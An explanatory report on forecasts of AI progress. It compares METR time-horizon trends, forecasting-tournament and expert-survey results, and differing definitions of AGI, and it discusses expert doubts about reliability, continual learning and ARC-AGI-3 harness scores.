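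Each tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans may not add the same difficulty for an AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, then rises fairly steadily. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

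This affects the older part of the series most. About three of the four doublings between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet fall in the easy range, so a trend that starts in 2023 probably overstates how much AI improved over those two years. But the increases since Claude 3.7 Sonnet have all been outside that range, and they came faster. Fithian's result is a good reason to doubt that the long-term trend is a straight line, but it does not account for the recent acceleration.

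The acceleration may be limited to work that is easy to check. Epoch AI looked for it on several measures and found it mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers. That makes it easier for companies to train models by trial and error.

### Forecasts that were too slow

The oldest large set of scored forecasts comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held between June and October 2022, just before ChatGPT was released. In it, 169 superforecasters and specialists made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. Both groups had underestimated AI progress but overestimated progress in climate technology, so they were not simply cautious about technology in general.

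Several of the AI questions were about what scores the best systems would reach on standard tests. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* lists three tests where both groups' forecasts were too low: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text).

The institute's later panel, LEAP, made a similar mistake with a harder test. In late 2025 it asked what share of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, the best model would solve. The median expert predicted 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent, about five years earlier than the median expert had predicted.

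The experts' forecast was closer than it sounds. A reader commented under the institute's post that the set had only 15 problems, so each was worth almost seven percentage points. GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best models before it had each solved only one, but together they had solved three. The experts were too pessimistic by about three problems, which is a real error but weak evidence about AI as a whole.

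LEAP's forecast for the time horizon is a clearer case. In spring 2026, the median forecasts for the longest 80 percent time horizon by the end of the year were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview on 8 May, three days before the survey closed. That already exceeded the public's median for December, and the experts' median allowed for only 18 more minutes of growth in the remaining seven and a half months. One very strong model accounts for the whole jump, and new models arrive irregularly, so the horizon can't be assumed to keep doubling every three weeks.

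People who follow the measure closely have also underestimated progress. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a 50 percent horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of less than about 15 hours and a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. She based this on the long-run trend, which gave a little under 20 hours, and raised the figure in case progress had sped up. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours the next month. By early March, Cotra no longer thought it plausible that AI agents would still fail half of 24-hour tasks by December, and she guessed that the horizon would be more than 100 hours, if anyone could measure it.

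### Forecasts that were too fast

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of deep learning, said in 2016 that people "should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026), a website that grades famous predictions, marks this one as missed. The number of radiologists in the United States rose by 17.3 percent between 2014 and 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024, and there is still a shortage of them.

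The site counts Hinton's prediction as wrong because AI did not displace radiologists. That outcome shows his advice was bad, but it does not quite test his forecast, which was about how well AI would read scans. AI could become better at reading scans without hospitals needing fewer radiologists.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, forecast that AI would write 90 percent of code by 2025, which the same site marks as a miss. That verdict depends partly on which companies' code is counted, because an AI company can use AI for far more of its programming than other businesses do. Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 also missed, as did Sam Altman's forecast that AI agents would join the workforce that year.

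By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger had settled five predictions and counted one as correct. That was Eliezer Yudkowsky's side of a bet with Paul Christiano about whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think did so with 35 points out of 42. The site chooses "the loudest public predictions", and bold predictions fail more often than dull ones, so one out of five is not a fair estimate of how often people are too optimistic about AI. The site also relies on other AI models to check its verdicts.

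The scenario *AI 2027* contains more precise forecasts. One was for SWE-bench, which tests whether AI can fix real software problems. In August 2025 a commenter in the LessWrong discussion of GPT-5 noted that the scenario had predicted a score of 85 percent by the end of that month. The best score was 75 percent, up from about 64 percent when the scenario came out in April, which was about half the predicted gain. Another commenter pointed out that on the scenario's fastest curve, the 80 percent time horizon would reach four hours by the end of 2025, while GPT-5's was 25 minutes. Readers made these comparisons partway through the year, so they show only that progress was behind schedule by then.

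Progress on the 80 percent horizon later made up some of the difference. In May 2026, METR measured a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, over seven times GPT-5's first figure, although METR had changed its tasks between the two measurements. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The blogger thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that this is several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*.

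Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, overestimated AI progress and then underestimated it within two years. He had seen reasonably strong arguments that the 50 percent horizon might reach eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5's was just over two. According to thezvi, he expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, far less than METR's estimate for Anthropic. This suggests that the timing of jumps is hard to predict even for someone who studies the subject full time.

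### Experts against superforecasters

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate over the 38 questions, and both did much better than educated members of the public. The superforecasters still underestimated AI progress, despite their strong forecasting records. In Epoch AI's study of forecasts for 2025, people who expected HLMI soon were not clearly more or less accurate than others.

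On LEAP, experts usually predict more progress than superforecasters when the two groups disagree. The time horizon is an exception, since the superforecasters' median date for eight-hour tasks was two years earlier than the experts'.

An early date for a test result doesn't always mean high expectations of AI. On another LEAP question, about when AI would beat superforecasters on a forecasting benchmark, the median superforecaster again said 2028 and the median expert 2030. Superforecasters quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* expected AI to win early partly because many of the benchmark's questions were about weather, sports and financial data, and because so many AI systems would take the test that one might pass by luck. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and has an interest in playing down AI's success, but the reasons come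 from the respondents themselves. Superforecasters may pay more attention than experts to how a question will be scored.

### Eight-hour tasks: the trend or the expert?

At the last reading before LEAP's survey closed, the 80 percent horizon was 3.1 hours. Reaching 8 hours takes another 1.37 doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months, it gets there in 5.5 months, in late October 2026. If it doubles every seven months, it gets there in 9.6 months, in late February 2027.

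The median expert forecast 2030. If the horizon didn't reach eight hours until the end of that year, its doubling time would have to be about 41 months, almost six times as long as the seven months in the trend.

Most of the experts had probably answered before METR published the 3.1-hour figure, but that explains little of the difference. Starting from 1.5 hours on 20 April, the seven-month trend reaches eight hours in September 2027. The experts' median forecast for December 2026, 3.4 hours, also implies a doubling about every seven months. Together, the two medians imply that the trend continues to the end of 2026 and then slows abruptly. That could happen if, for example, companies run short of money or computing power, but nothing in METR's series pointed to it.

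A better defence of the experts is that METR overstates how long tasks take people. People who know a project well may need as little as a tenth of the time that METR's contractors take. Dividing the 3.1-hour horizon by ten gives 19 minutes, which would have to double about 4.7 times to reach eight hours. That would take about 19 months on the fast trend, until December 2027, or 33 months on the slow one, until February 2029. Even with this large correction, both dates fall before the end of 2030.

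Figures from real work look similar to that corrected horizon. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data that OpenAI and Google published in autumn 2026 on tasks inside the companies. He calculates that AI succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. His OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because he allows for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools.

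Naam compares these real-work figures with his estimates of how the same companies' models would score on METR's test, which he bases on their scores on a broad index of AI capabilities. The estimates are 41 times the real-work figure for Google and 33 times for OpenAI. OpenAI's estimate is almost nine hours, so AI may already have passed the eight-hour mark on METR's kind of task, though this is an extrapolation. Naam also says that *AI 2027* overestimated the length of real tasks by a factor of more than 100. This counts less against the scenario than it seems to, because its forecast was on METR's scale, and Naam acknowledges that *AI 2027* expected a gap between that scale and real work.

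Naam's more important finding is that the 80 percent horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend implies. Sixteen minutes is 4.9 doublings from eight hours, so even if the horizon doubled every seven months, AI would reach eight-hour tasks there in the second half of 2029. If it doubled every ten months, AI would reach them in late 2030, close to the median expert's forecast.

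Five months at one company is too short to establish a rate, particularly since OpenAI changed its method between its two reports. Its figures also show fast improvement at lower reliability. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that success on research tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13 to 35 percent from March to October. Performance is still low in other workplaces. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for employees, including the two that lead its capabilities index.

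LEAP asked about software tasks on METR's benchmark, where the trend is much better supported than the median expert's forecast of 2030. That date would be very surprising for the benchmark unless METR becomes unable to measure horizons that long. But 2030 is quite reasonable as a forecast of when AI will reliably do a day's work inside a company, and it could even be early. Another year of monthly figures from OpenAI and Google would do more to settle that question than longer tasks on METR's test, because the disagreement is now mostly about how fast AI is improving at work that no program can score.

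## When do experts expect human-level AI?

Published forecasts for human-level AI range from 2026 to the next century, in large part because people answered different questions in different years.

The longest series of forecast dates comes from ESPAI. In every round, AI Impacts has asked researchers when they expect two milestones. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is reached when machines can do every task, including plumbing and surgery as well as office work, better and more cheaply than workers. Full automation of labor is reached when machines could carry out every occupation. AI Impacts tells respondents to ignore anything where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

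| Survey round | Even chance of HLMI | Years away | Even chance of full automation of labor | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 | 56 years |

The HLMI dates and the latest date for full automation come from Portfolio.hu. The earlier dates for full automation come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which gives the 2022 forecast for HLMI as 2060 instead of 2059.

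The forecast date for HLMI hardly moved between 2016 and 2022. It then moved 12 years earlier in about 15 months, a period that included the release of ChatGPT, and another five years earlier by the end of 2024. AI Impacts invited people from six venues in 2023 instead of two, but respondents from the new venues held similar views to those from the old ones. Question wording doesn't explain the change either. In 2023, even the half of respondents who were asked the version that produces later dates put HLMI 34 years away, less than the 37 years for all respondents combined in 2022.

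Müller and Bostrom polled experts in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The median respondent saw an even chance of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050, and a nine in ten chance by 2075. Their milestone required machines to do most professions as well as a typical person. Researchers now give roughly the same date for the harder milestone that shares this name, so expert opinion has changed more in 12 years than the dates alone suggest.

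### How three answers become one date

Each date in the table combines answers from people who gave years for set probabilities and people who gave probabilities for set numbers of years. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis of the data, reports that in 2023 those who gave years had median answers of 5, 20 and 50 years for a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of HLMI. Those who gave probabilities had median answers of 10, 30 and 50 percent for HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years.

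Suppose one respondent gives the first set of answers and another gives the second. AI Impacts fits each person's three points with a gamma distribution, a skewed curve with a long tail toward distant years. For 2043, 20 years after the survey, the first person's curve is at about 50 percent and the second's is at about 30 percent, so the average is 40 percent. The average reaches 50 percent around 2050, which would be the headline date for these two people, though neither mentioned that year.

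A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can pass exactly through two of a person's points but usually misses the third. Some misses are large. One respondent thought a milestone was 90 percent likely within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98 percent. Adamczewski replaced these curves with ones that pass through all three points, but the combined result hardly changed.

The method of averaging matters more. AI Impacts can't average the years people give, because a few give enormous numbers. The mean answer for an even chance of HLMI was 1,310 years, while the median was 20. Averaging the probabilities for each year avoids this problem but produces a very long tail. In the 2023 survey, the average curve for HLMI reached 20 percent in 2031, 50 percent in 2047 and 80 percent only in 2110. Quoting only 2047 leaves out the 20 percent chance of HLMI within eight years of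 the survey and the 20 percent chance that it takes more than 87 years.

The tail is far longer for full automation of labor, where the curve reached 20 percent in 2051 and 80 percent in 2843. Adamczewski found that one large group of respondents gave probabilities close to zero for 2080 and 2100, while another gave probabilities close to 100 percent. The headline date of 2116 falls between these two groups and describes neither well. It is also unstable, because where a curve is this flat, a change of ten percentage points in the average can move the date by decades. That probably helps explain why the date moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022 and then 48 years earlier by 2023.

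Adamczewski prefers to take the median probability for each year, which gives less weight to the extremes, but he has "very low" confidence that this is an improvement. There may be no right answer, since a median hides a minority with strong views and a mean mixes those views with everyone else's.

### Why are the dates for tasks and occupations so far apart?

The dates for tasks and occupations are more than half a century apart in every round, although they should nearly coincide because occupations consist of tasks. The gap is already present in the raw answers. Among respondents who gave years in 2023, the median answer for a 50 percent chance was 20 years for tasks and 70 years for occupations. Among those who gave probabilities, the median chance within 20 years was 30 percent for tasks and 2 percent for occupations.

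*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* offers several possible explanations without choosing one. The difference could be purely a framing effect, if the two questions describe the same event. Respondents may also see tasks and occupations as less closely connected than the researchers do. In addition, only the HLMI question tells people to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", and only the question about full automation comes after a series of questions about particular jobs.

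The assumption about disruption can't explain much of the gap between the two forecasts. The 2023 curve for HLMI passes 50 percent by 2051, when the curve for full automation is at 20 percent. For the assumption alone to explain that, respondents would have to believe there was about a 60 percent chance that war, a ban or some other disruption would stop the research before then.

The questions about particular jobs are a more promising explanation. Respondents first forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to go, and forecast when machines could replace it, before they forecast full automation. Someone who has just said that machines won't be able to replace priests for another century would contradict themselves by answering that every occupation will be automatable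 by 2045. People who answered the HLMI question didn't have to think of an especially hard occupation first.

If this is the cause, we still can't tell which date to trust. Thinking of a hard case could correct an oversight, which would mean the HLMI date is too early. It could also lead people to dwell on one unusual job, which would mean the date for full automation is too late. AI Impacts could learn more by asking some respondents to name the hardest task before they forecast HLMI.

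In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts also asked researchers how far their own area had progressed toward human-level performance since they started working in it. If progress continued at the same rate, the median area would get there in 19 years. That is close to the 24 years forecast for HLMI and far from the 93 years forecast for full automation. But this only weakly supports the earlier date, because an area of AI research, such as computer vision, can reach human level long before machines can do everything.

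Adamczewski treats the two questions as different wordings of the same one and combines the answers. His combined curve puts the chance of full automation at 20 percent by 2048, 50 percent by 2073 and 80 percent by 2103. The middle date is hard to interpret because it is a compromise between two contradictory sets of answers. The spread is more informative. A quarter of the respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 below 1 percent, and another quarter put it above 60 percent. For a short summary, he suggests quoting the range from 2048 to 2103 without the middle date.

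People mostly quote the HLMI date. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that gave a date for either milestone. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both the HLMI date and the date for full automation.

### A more demanding definition of AGI

In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI). Under its definition, a commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, someone better than nine in ten of their colleagues, in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in each job and cost no more than five times as much to run as human labor. The comparison is with professionals as of 2025, so any later improvement they make with AI's help doesn't raise the standard.

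The Forecasting Research Institute first asked experts for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. The median expert said 80 percent. The institute then asked when this would happen, assuming that it does. The median forecast was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The range from 2039 to 2065 shows how uncertain a typical expert is, not how much the experts differ from one another. Superforecasters also said 80 percent, with a median of 2047.

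A headline that says "experts expect AGI by 2050" ignores the first half of the question. To get the overall chance of AGI by 2050, we need to multiply the chance that it arrives this century by the chance that, if so, it arrives by 2050:

$$0.80 \times 0.50 = 0.40$$

The same calculation gives about 20 percent by 2039 and 60 percent by 2065. The overall chance reaches 50 percent around 2057, halfway between the dates for 40 and 60 percent.

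These figures are approximate, because the expert with the median answer to the first question may not have the median answer to the second. Suppose one expert gives an 80 percent chance of AGI this century and, if it comes, a 20 percent chance that it comes by 2050. A second gives 95 and 50 percent. A third, who thinks AGI will come soon or not at all, gives 30 and 90 percent. Multiplying the medians, 80 and 50 percent, gives 40 percent. But the experts' overall chances of AGI by 2050 are 16, 47.5 and 27 percent, so the true median is 27 percent. The institute could avoid this problem by multiplying each expert's two answers before taking the median.

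LEAP's date is 8 or 15 years later than ESPAI's 2042 date for HLMI, depending on whether we use 2050 or 2057 for LEAP. We might have expected it to be earlier, because machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, including physical tasks, would almost certainly meet LEAP's definition too. LEAP's experts also answered about 16 months later, after AI had improved a great deal. The comparison using 2057 is slightly unfair to them, because only ESPAI's respondents were told to assume that science continues undisrupted.

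One possible reason is that LEAP's question covers "every" occupation, which makes it more like ESPAI's question about full automation than its question about tasks. LEAP's date falls between the dates for those two ESPAI questions. The surveys also had different respondents, and LEAP's experts had to predict a vote as well as a technology. No published result distinguishes between these explanations.

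### Forecasts of a few years

Leaders of AI companies give much earlier dates. In early 2026, a review by Sarma and colleagues reported that some expected AGI within one to four years. In March 2025, Barfield quoted Dario Amodei of Anthropic as saying that AGI "could come as early as 2026", and reported that many researchers dismissed such claims as marketing.

Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, said earlier in 2026 that he was "70 to 80% there", according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. He expected AGI "within the next couple years" and described it as AI that can do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer, though it would be much better at some tasks than others. In September, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, he said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that "AGI has arrived". AGI Society's *Evaluating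 Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test.

Huang had previously given a definition of AGI that was easy to meet. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had already been achieved, meaning that an AI agent could create an app that was briefly worth a billion dollars. In the same interview, he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero.

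Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from its users, defines AGI by set thresholds on tests of what AI can do. Sarma and colleagues report that the forecasts there have moved from about 50 years away to about five as of 2025, or around 2030, even for versions of the question that require skill with robots. Fixed criteria make a question easier to settle, but an AI could pass every listed test and still be unable to do many jobs.

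The 103 researchers polled by Cybernews gave similar dates. Playtech reports that 22.3 percent said AGI already exists, 24.3 percent expected it within two years, and 19.4 percent expected it in three to five years. Together, these groups make up about 68 of the 103 researchers.

More than half of the same researchers, about 54 people, also said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough. At least 19 of them must therefore be among the 68 who think AGI already exists or will exist within five years. Presumably most of those 19 expect the breakthrough soon. So researchers who think today's methods are not enough don't necessarily expect AGI to arrive late.

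Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave some of the most recent forecasts in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on 27 November 2026. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, summarises Kokotajlo as expecting superintelligence in 2027. Kokotajlo was more cautious in the interview itself, saying it was "slightly more likely than not" that AI companies would fully automate AI research in 2027, but that it might take until 2028 or 2029.

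Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040, which was the late forecast in this conversation but is much earlier than his previous one. When he was launching Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, he appeared on an episode of Patel's podcast that opened with the claim that AGI would take another three decades.

### Comparing like with like

| Who answered | When | What has to exist | Answer |
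|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (ESPAI) | December 2024 | HLMI: machines can do every task, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than workers | Even chance by 2042 |
| AI researchers (ESPAI) | December 2024 | Full automation of labor: machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than workers | Even chance by 2098 |
| Experts (LEAP) | April to May 2026 | AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
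| Superforecasters (LEAP) | April to May 2026 | The same | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
| Metaculus users | Reported in early 2026 | AI that reaches set thresholds on tests, including robotics in some versions | Around 2030 |
| 103 researchers (Cybernews) | October 2026 | AI that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training | 22.3% say it exists; another 43.7% expect it within five years |
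| Greg Brockman, OpenAI | Earlier in 2026 | AI that can do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer | "Within the next couple years" |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | November 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert, after an intelligence explosion | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | The same | About 20% before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation, which Patel's summary does not define | Median 2040 |

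Different definitions explain the largest part of the gap between "AGI already exists" and "AGI in 2050". Cybernews asked about AI that can do a wide range of tasks as well as one well-trained person. LEAP's definition requires AI to do nearly all the tasks in every office job, at a standard that nine in ten professionals don't reach. The same person could reasonably say that the first kind of AI exists and that the second is decades away. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* also describes the "already exists" answers as a sign that researchers still disagree about what AGI means.

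The Cybernews poll shows how much the definition matters. The same people answered questions about AGI and about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best human experts in many fields. Only 5.9 percent said superintelligence exists, compared with 22.3 percent for AGI. The share who thought a fundamental breakthrough was necessary was 69.6 percent for superintelligence and 52.4 percent for AGI.

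Huang's disagreement with the surveys mostly disappears too, since creating a short-lived app business is a much lower bar than doing every job. Brockman's disagreement remains, because his description of AGI covers roughly the same work as LEAP's, although he doesn't require 90th-percentile performance or limit the cost. LEAP's median expert gives AI that meets its description only about a 20 percent chance of arriving by 2039, more than a decade after Brockman expects AGI. LEAP's extra requirements might account for a few years of the difference, but probably not all of it. Brockman's inside knowledge or self-interest could explain the rest.

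Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree less than their medians suggest, in part because the medians are for different milestones. Kokotajlo expects AI that surpasses every human expert within about two years, while Erdil expects full automation in 2040. Both also forecast the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that makes AI more competent than any expert. Erdil puts it at around 20 percent and Kokotajlo at over 50 percent, and according to Patel, they agreed that this is not a huge difference. Yet it is enough to put one person's median in the next few years and another's in the distant future, even if they agree about everything else.

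Erdil disagrees more with LEAP's experts than with Kokotajlo. Although he is the sceptic in his conversation with Kokotajlo, he gives about a 20 percent chance of AI better than any expert before 2029. The median LEAP expert gives about the same chance of AGI by 2039, even though LEAP's definition of AGI is probably easier to meet. LEAP's experts answered six months earlier and some may have changed their minds since, but probably not by enough to close a ten-year gap.

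ESPAI's two dates differ even though their definitions match. Both sets of answers came from random parts of the same group of researchers, so the gap isn't a disagreement between two camps with different information. Most likely, many AI researchers have no settled view about when machines will be able to do everything, and their answer depends on what the question brings to mind.

Other researchers disagree even in long interviews, where they can explain what they mean. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The researchers largely agreed that AI would next get better at coding and mathematics and gradually go from an assistant to an autonomous developer of AI. They disagreed about how long this would take and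 what would happen afterwards, with those at universities more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies.

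## Which abilities do experts doubt AI will soon have?

Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive depend partly on whether companies can build it by improving their current methods. Researchers who doubt that they can usually point to abilities that today's systems lack or have only in part, mainly working reliably on long tasks, learning from experience, handling unfamiliar problems, doing physical work and having original scientific ideas.

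### Are today's methods enough?

The best-known evidence is a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, for a report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). It surveyed 475 people, two-thirds of them based at universities and about a fifth of them students. Of those who answered, 76 percent said it was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI. Scaling up means training larger models with more data and computing power.

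Journalists have turned this into several different questions. TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy* says it is about adding computing power and data to current models. The headline of The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* makes it about language models, and Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* makes it about neural networks alone. Someone could doubt that bigger models will be enough and still expect a new way of training the same neural networks to work.

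"Current approaches" also meant something different in early 2025. AAAI describes "large reasoning models", which work through a problem step by step before they answer, as research aimed at fixing the weaknesses of language models. Such models have since become standard. A respondent who answered "unlikely" may have been right about the methods of 2024 and might still answer differently in 2026.

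The 76 percent probably doesn't describe all 475 respondents either, although TechSpot reports it that way. AAAI let respondents choose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55 percent chose reasoning and 31 percent chose *embodied AI* (AI with a physical body), so those who answered the AGI question were probably a smaller group with a particular interest in AGI.

The same problem affects a result about *symbolic AI*, the older approach in which programs apply explicit rules to explicit facts. Of the people who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8 percent thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic. That is about a third of all respondents, but The Decoder reported it as "over 60 percent of researchers". It is also unclear how to measure such a share, because a language model that uses a calculator or runs a program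 it has just written already combines symbolic and neural techniques.

In the Cybernews poll of October 2026, 52.4 percent of respondents thought AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4 percent said current methods are enough, and 26.2 percent said they might be, Playtech reports. The fall from 76 to 52 percent does not necessarily show that experts changed their minds, because the two surveys had different respondents and asked different questions. A researcher who thinks that scaling will fail but that a clever combination of known ideas will succeed would be counted in the 76 percent but not in the 52 percent.

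The critics object for different reasons. In IBM's *Beyond big models*, Francesca Rossi, who led the AAAI study, said that AI "still struggles with fundamental reasoning tasks". That objection has weakened now that AI systems solve olympiad problems at gold-medal level. TechSpot reports that Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who contributed to the study, called the huge investments in scaling misplaced because no comparable effort went into understanding what was going on, an objection that would hold even if scaling worked.

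Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus both reject the idea that language models alone will reach human-level intelligence, but they favour different approaches. LeCun wants systems built around an internal model of the world. In September 2026 he called language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*. Marcus has long argued for combining neural networks with symbolic AI. That same month he disputed that GPT-6 Astra is AGI, according to Expansión's *AGI has arrived*.

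Some people at the companies scaling up current methods also have doubts about them. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that "maybe we need one or two more breakthroughs before we'll get to AGI", as Fortune (2026) reports. His definition of AGI is unusually demanding, requiring all the cognitive abilities people have, including the creativity of the most admired scientists and artists. AI could fall short of that and still do most office jobs.

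### Reliability over long tasks

A long task gives an AI agent many chances to go wrong. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time, and a single mistake ruins the task. It would finish a 100-step task 37 percent of the time, and a 500-step task less than 1 percent of the time. If real work is like this, AI will need far lower error rates before it can be left to work on a project unsupervised for a month.

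But a mistake only ruins a task if it goes uncorrected, and people correct most of theirs. If the agent caught and fixed nine in ten of its mistakes, only one step in 1,000 would stay wrong, and it would finish the 100-step task about 90 percent of the time. An agent that gets better at checking its work can therefore complete much longer tasks, even if it makes mistakes just as often.

On METR's tasks of similar length, GPT-5 usually succeeded at a given task every time or failed every time, whereas random slips would have produced mixed results on most of them. Many of the failures seem to come from kinds of work the model couldn't do at all, and more careful checking would not have helped with those.

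Some work is also harder to check, such as a business strategy, which can't be tested the way code can. AAAI describes language models' reasoning as plausible but not guaranteed to be correct, and considers such guarantees particularly important for agents that act on their own. It also says most scientists are pessimistic that the problem of factual accuracy will be solved in the near future. One partial remedy is to have the model look up relevant documents and answer from them, but a model that searches the whole web can repeat satire as fact.

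Using figures from its own research, OpenAI estimates that AI's success rate on tasks of four to eight hours nearly tripled between March and October 2026, but that AI still fails at about two in three of them.

### Learning after training

A language model normally stops learning when its training ends. During a task, it can use whatever fits into its *context window*, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. But it starts the next task with no memory of the last one unless other software supplies it. Hassabis included continual learning in his list of missing abilities, along with learning from only a few examples, better long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning.

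People who know a project well can work much faster than METR's contractors because they have learned on the job. An AI agent that always works like a talented newcomer might outperform a human colleague on the colleague's first day, but it would fall further behind as the colleague gained experience. This is one reason to expect AI to do well on tests but worse in jobs.

The usual reply is that AI doesn't have to learn the way people do. An agent can write notes and search them later, and a larger context window lets it reread more of them at once. Companies release new models every few months, and can train each one on what they learned from the last. On this view, continual learning is mostly an engineering problem, and the companies have partly solved it.

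Notes and retraining are both limited substitutes. Notes work well for facts, such as which reports a client wants and in what format, but less well for skills, because an electrician can't pass on ten years of experience by writing it down. Retraining can build skills, but it happens on the AI developer's schedule and usually produces one model for all customers rather than one that has learned a particular job. How much these limits matter depends on how much of a job is skill that people can't write down, which probably varies a great deal between jobs.

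### Handling new problems

Emily Bender thinks language models mainly imitate patterns in their training data. If she is right, they should do badly on problems unlike anything in that data. Ordinary tests can't check this well, because the training data is so large that it probably includes problems similar to those on the test.

The ARC Prize Foundation designed ARC-AGI-3, which it released in March 2026, to avoid this. The test consists of small, game-like environments without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things out. The foundation says people can solve all of the environments. At release, the best score by a leading AI model was 0.5 percent, which looked like strong support for the sceptics.

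Their advantage did not last. Claude Opus 5 scored 30 percent in July. On 3 September, the foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), 62.7 percent with one harness and 99.9 percent with another.

A *harness* is the software around a model that turns it into an agent. It describes the game to the model, carries out the model's moves, and controls what the model sees next. In a long game, the record of past moves can outgrow the context window, so the harness must drop some of it, summarize it, or store it where the model can look it up. If a model works out a rule in its first 50 moves and the harness drops those moves, the model may have to work out the rule again.

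The foundation compares models using its standard harness, which treats every company's model alike. Astra scored 62.7 percent with that harness. The harness that produced the 99.9 percent score uses context-management features that OpenAI designed.

On one reading, Astra can master unfamiliar games almost perfectly, but the standard harness hides this by handling the model's memory badly. People keep their memories while they play, so a fair comparison should allow Astra a good memory too. OpenAI says that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3", meaning that it has reached the top of the scale, so the test can no longer measure improvement.

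The other reading is that 37 of the 99.9 points came from software that people wrote. Dealing with something new includes deciding what to remember, and on this reading OpenAI's engineers made some of those decisions in advance. The Next Web took this view in the headline of its report, "OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model." The foundation says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI.

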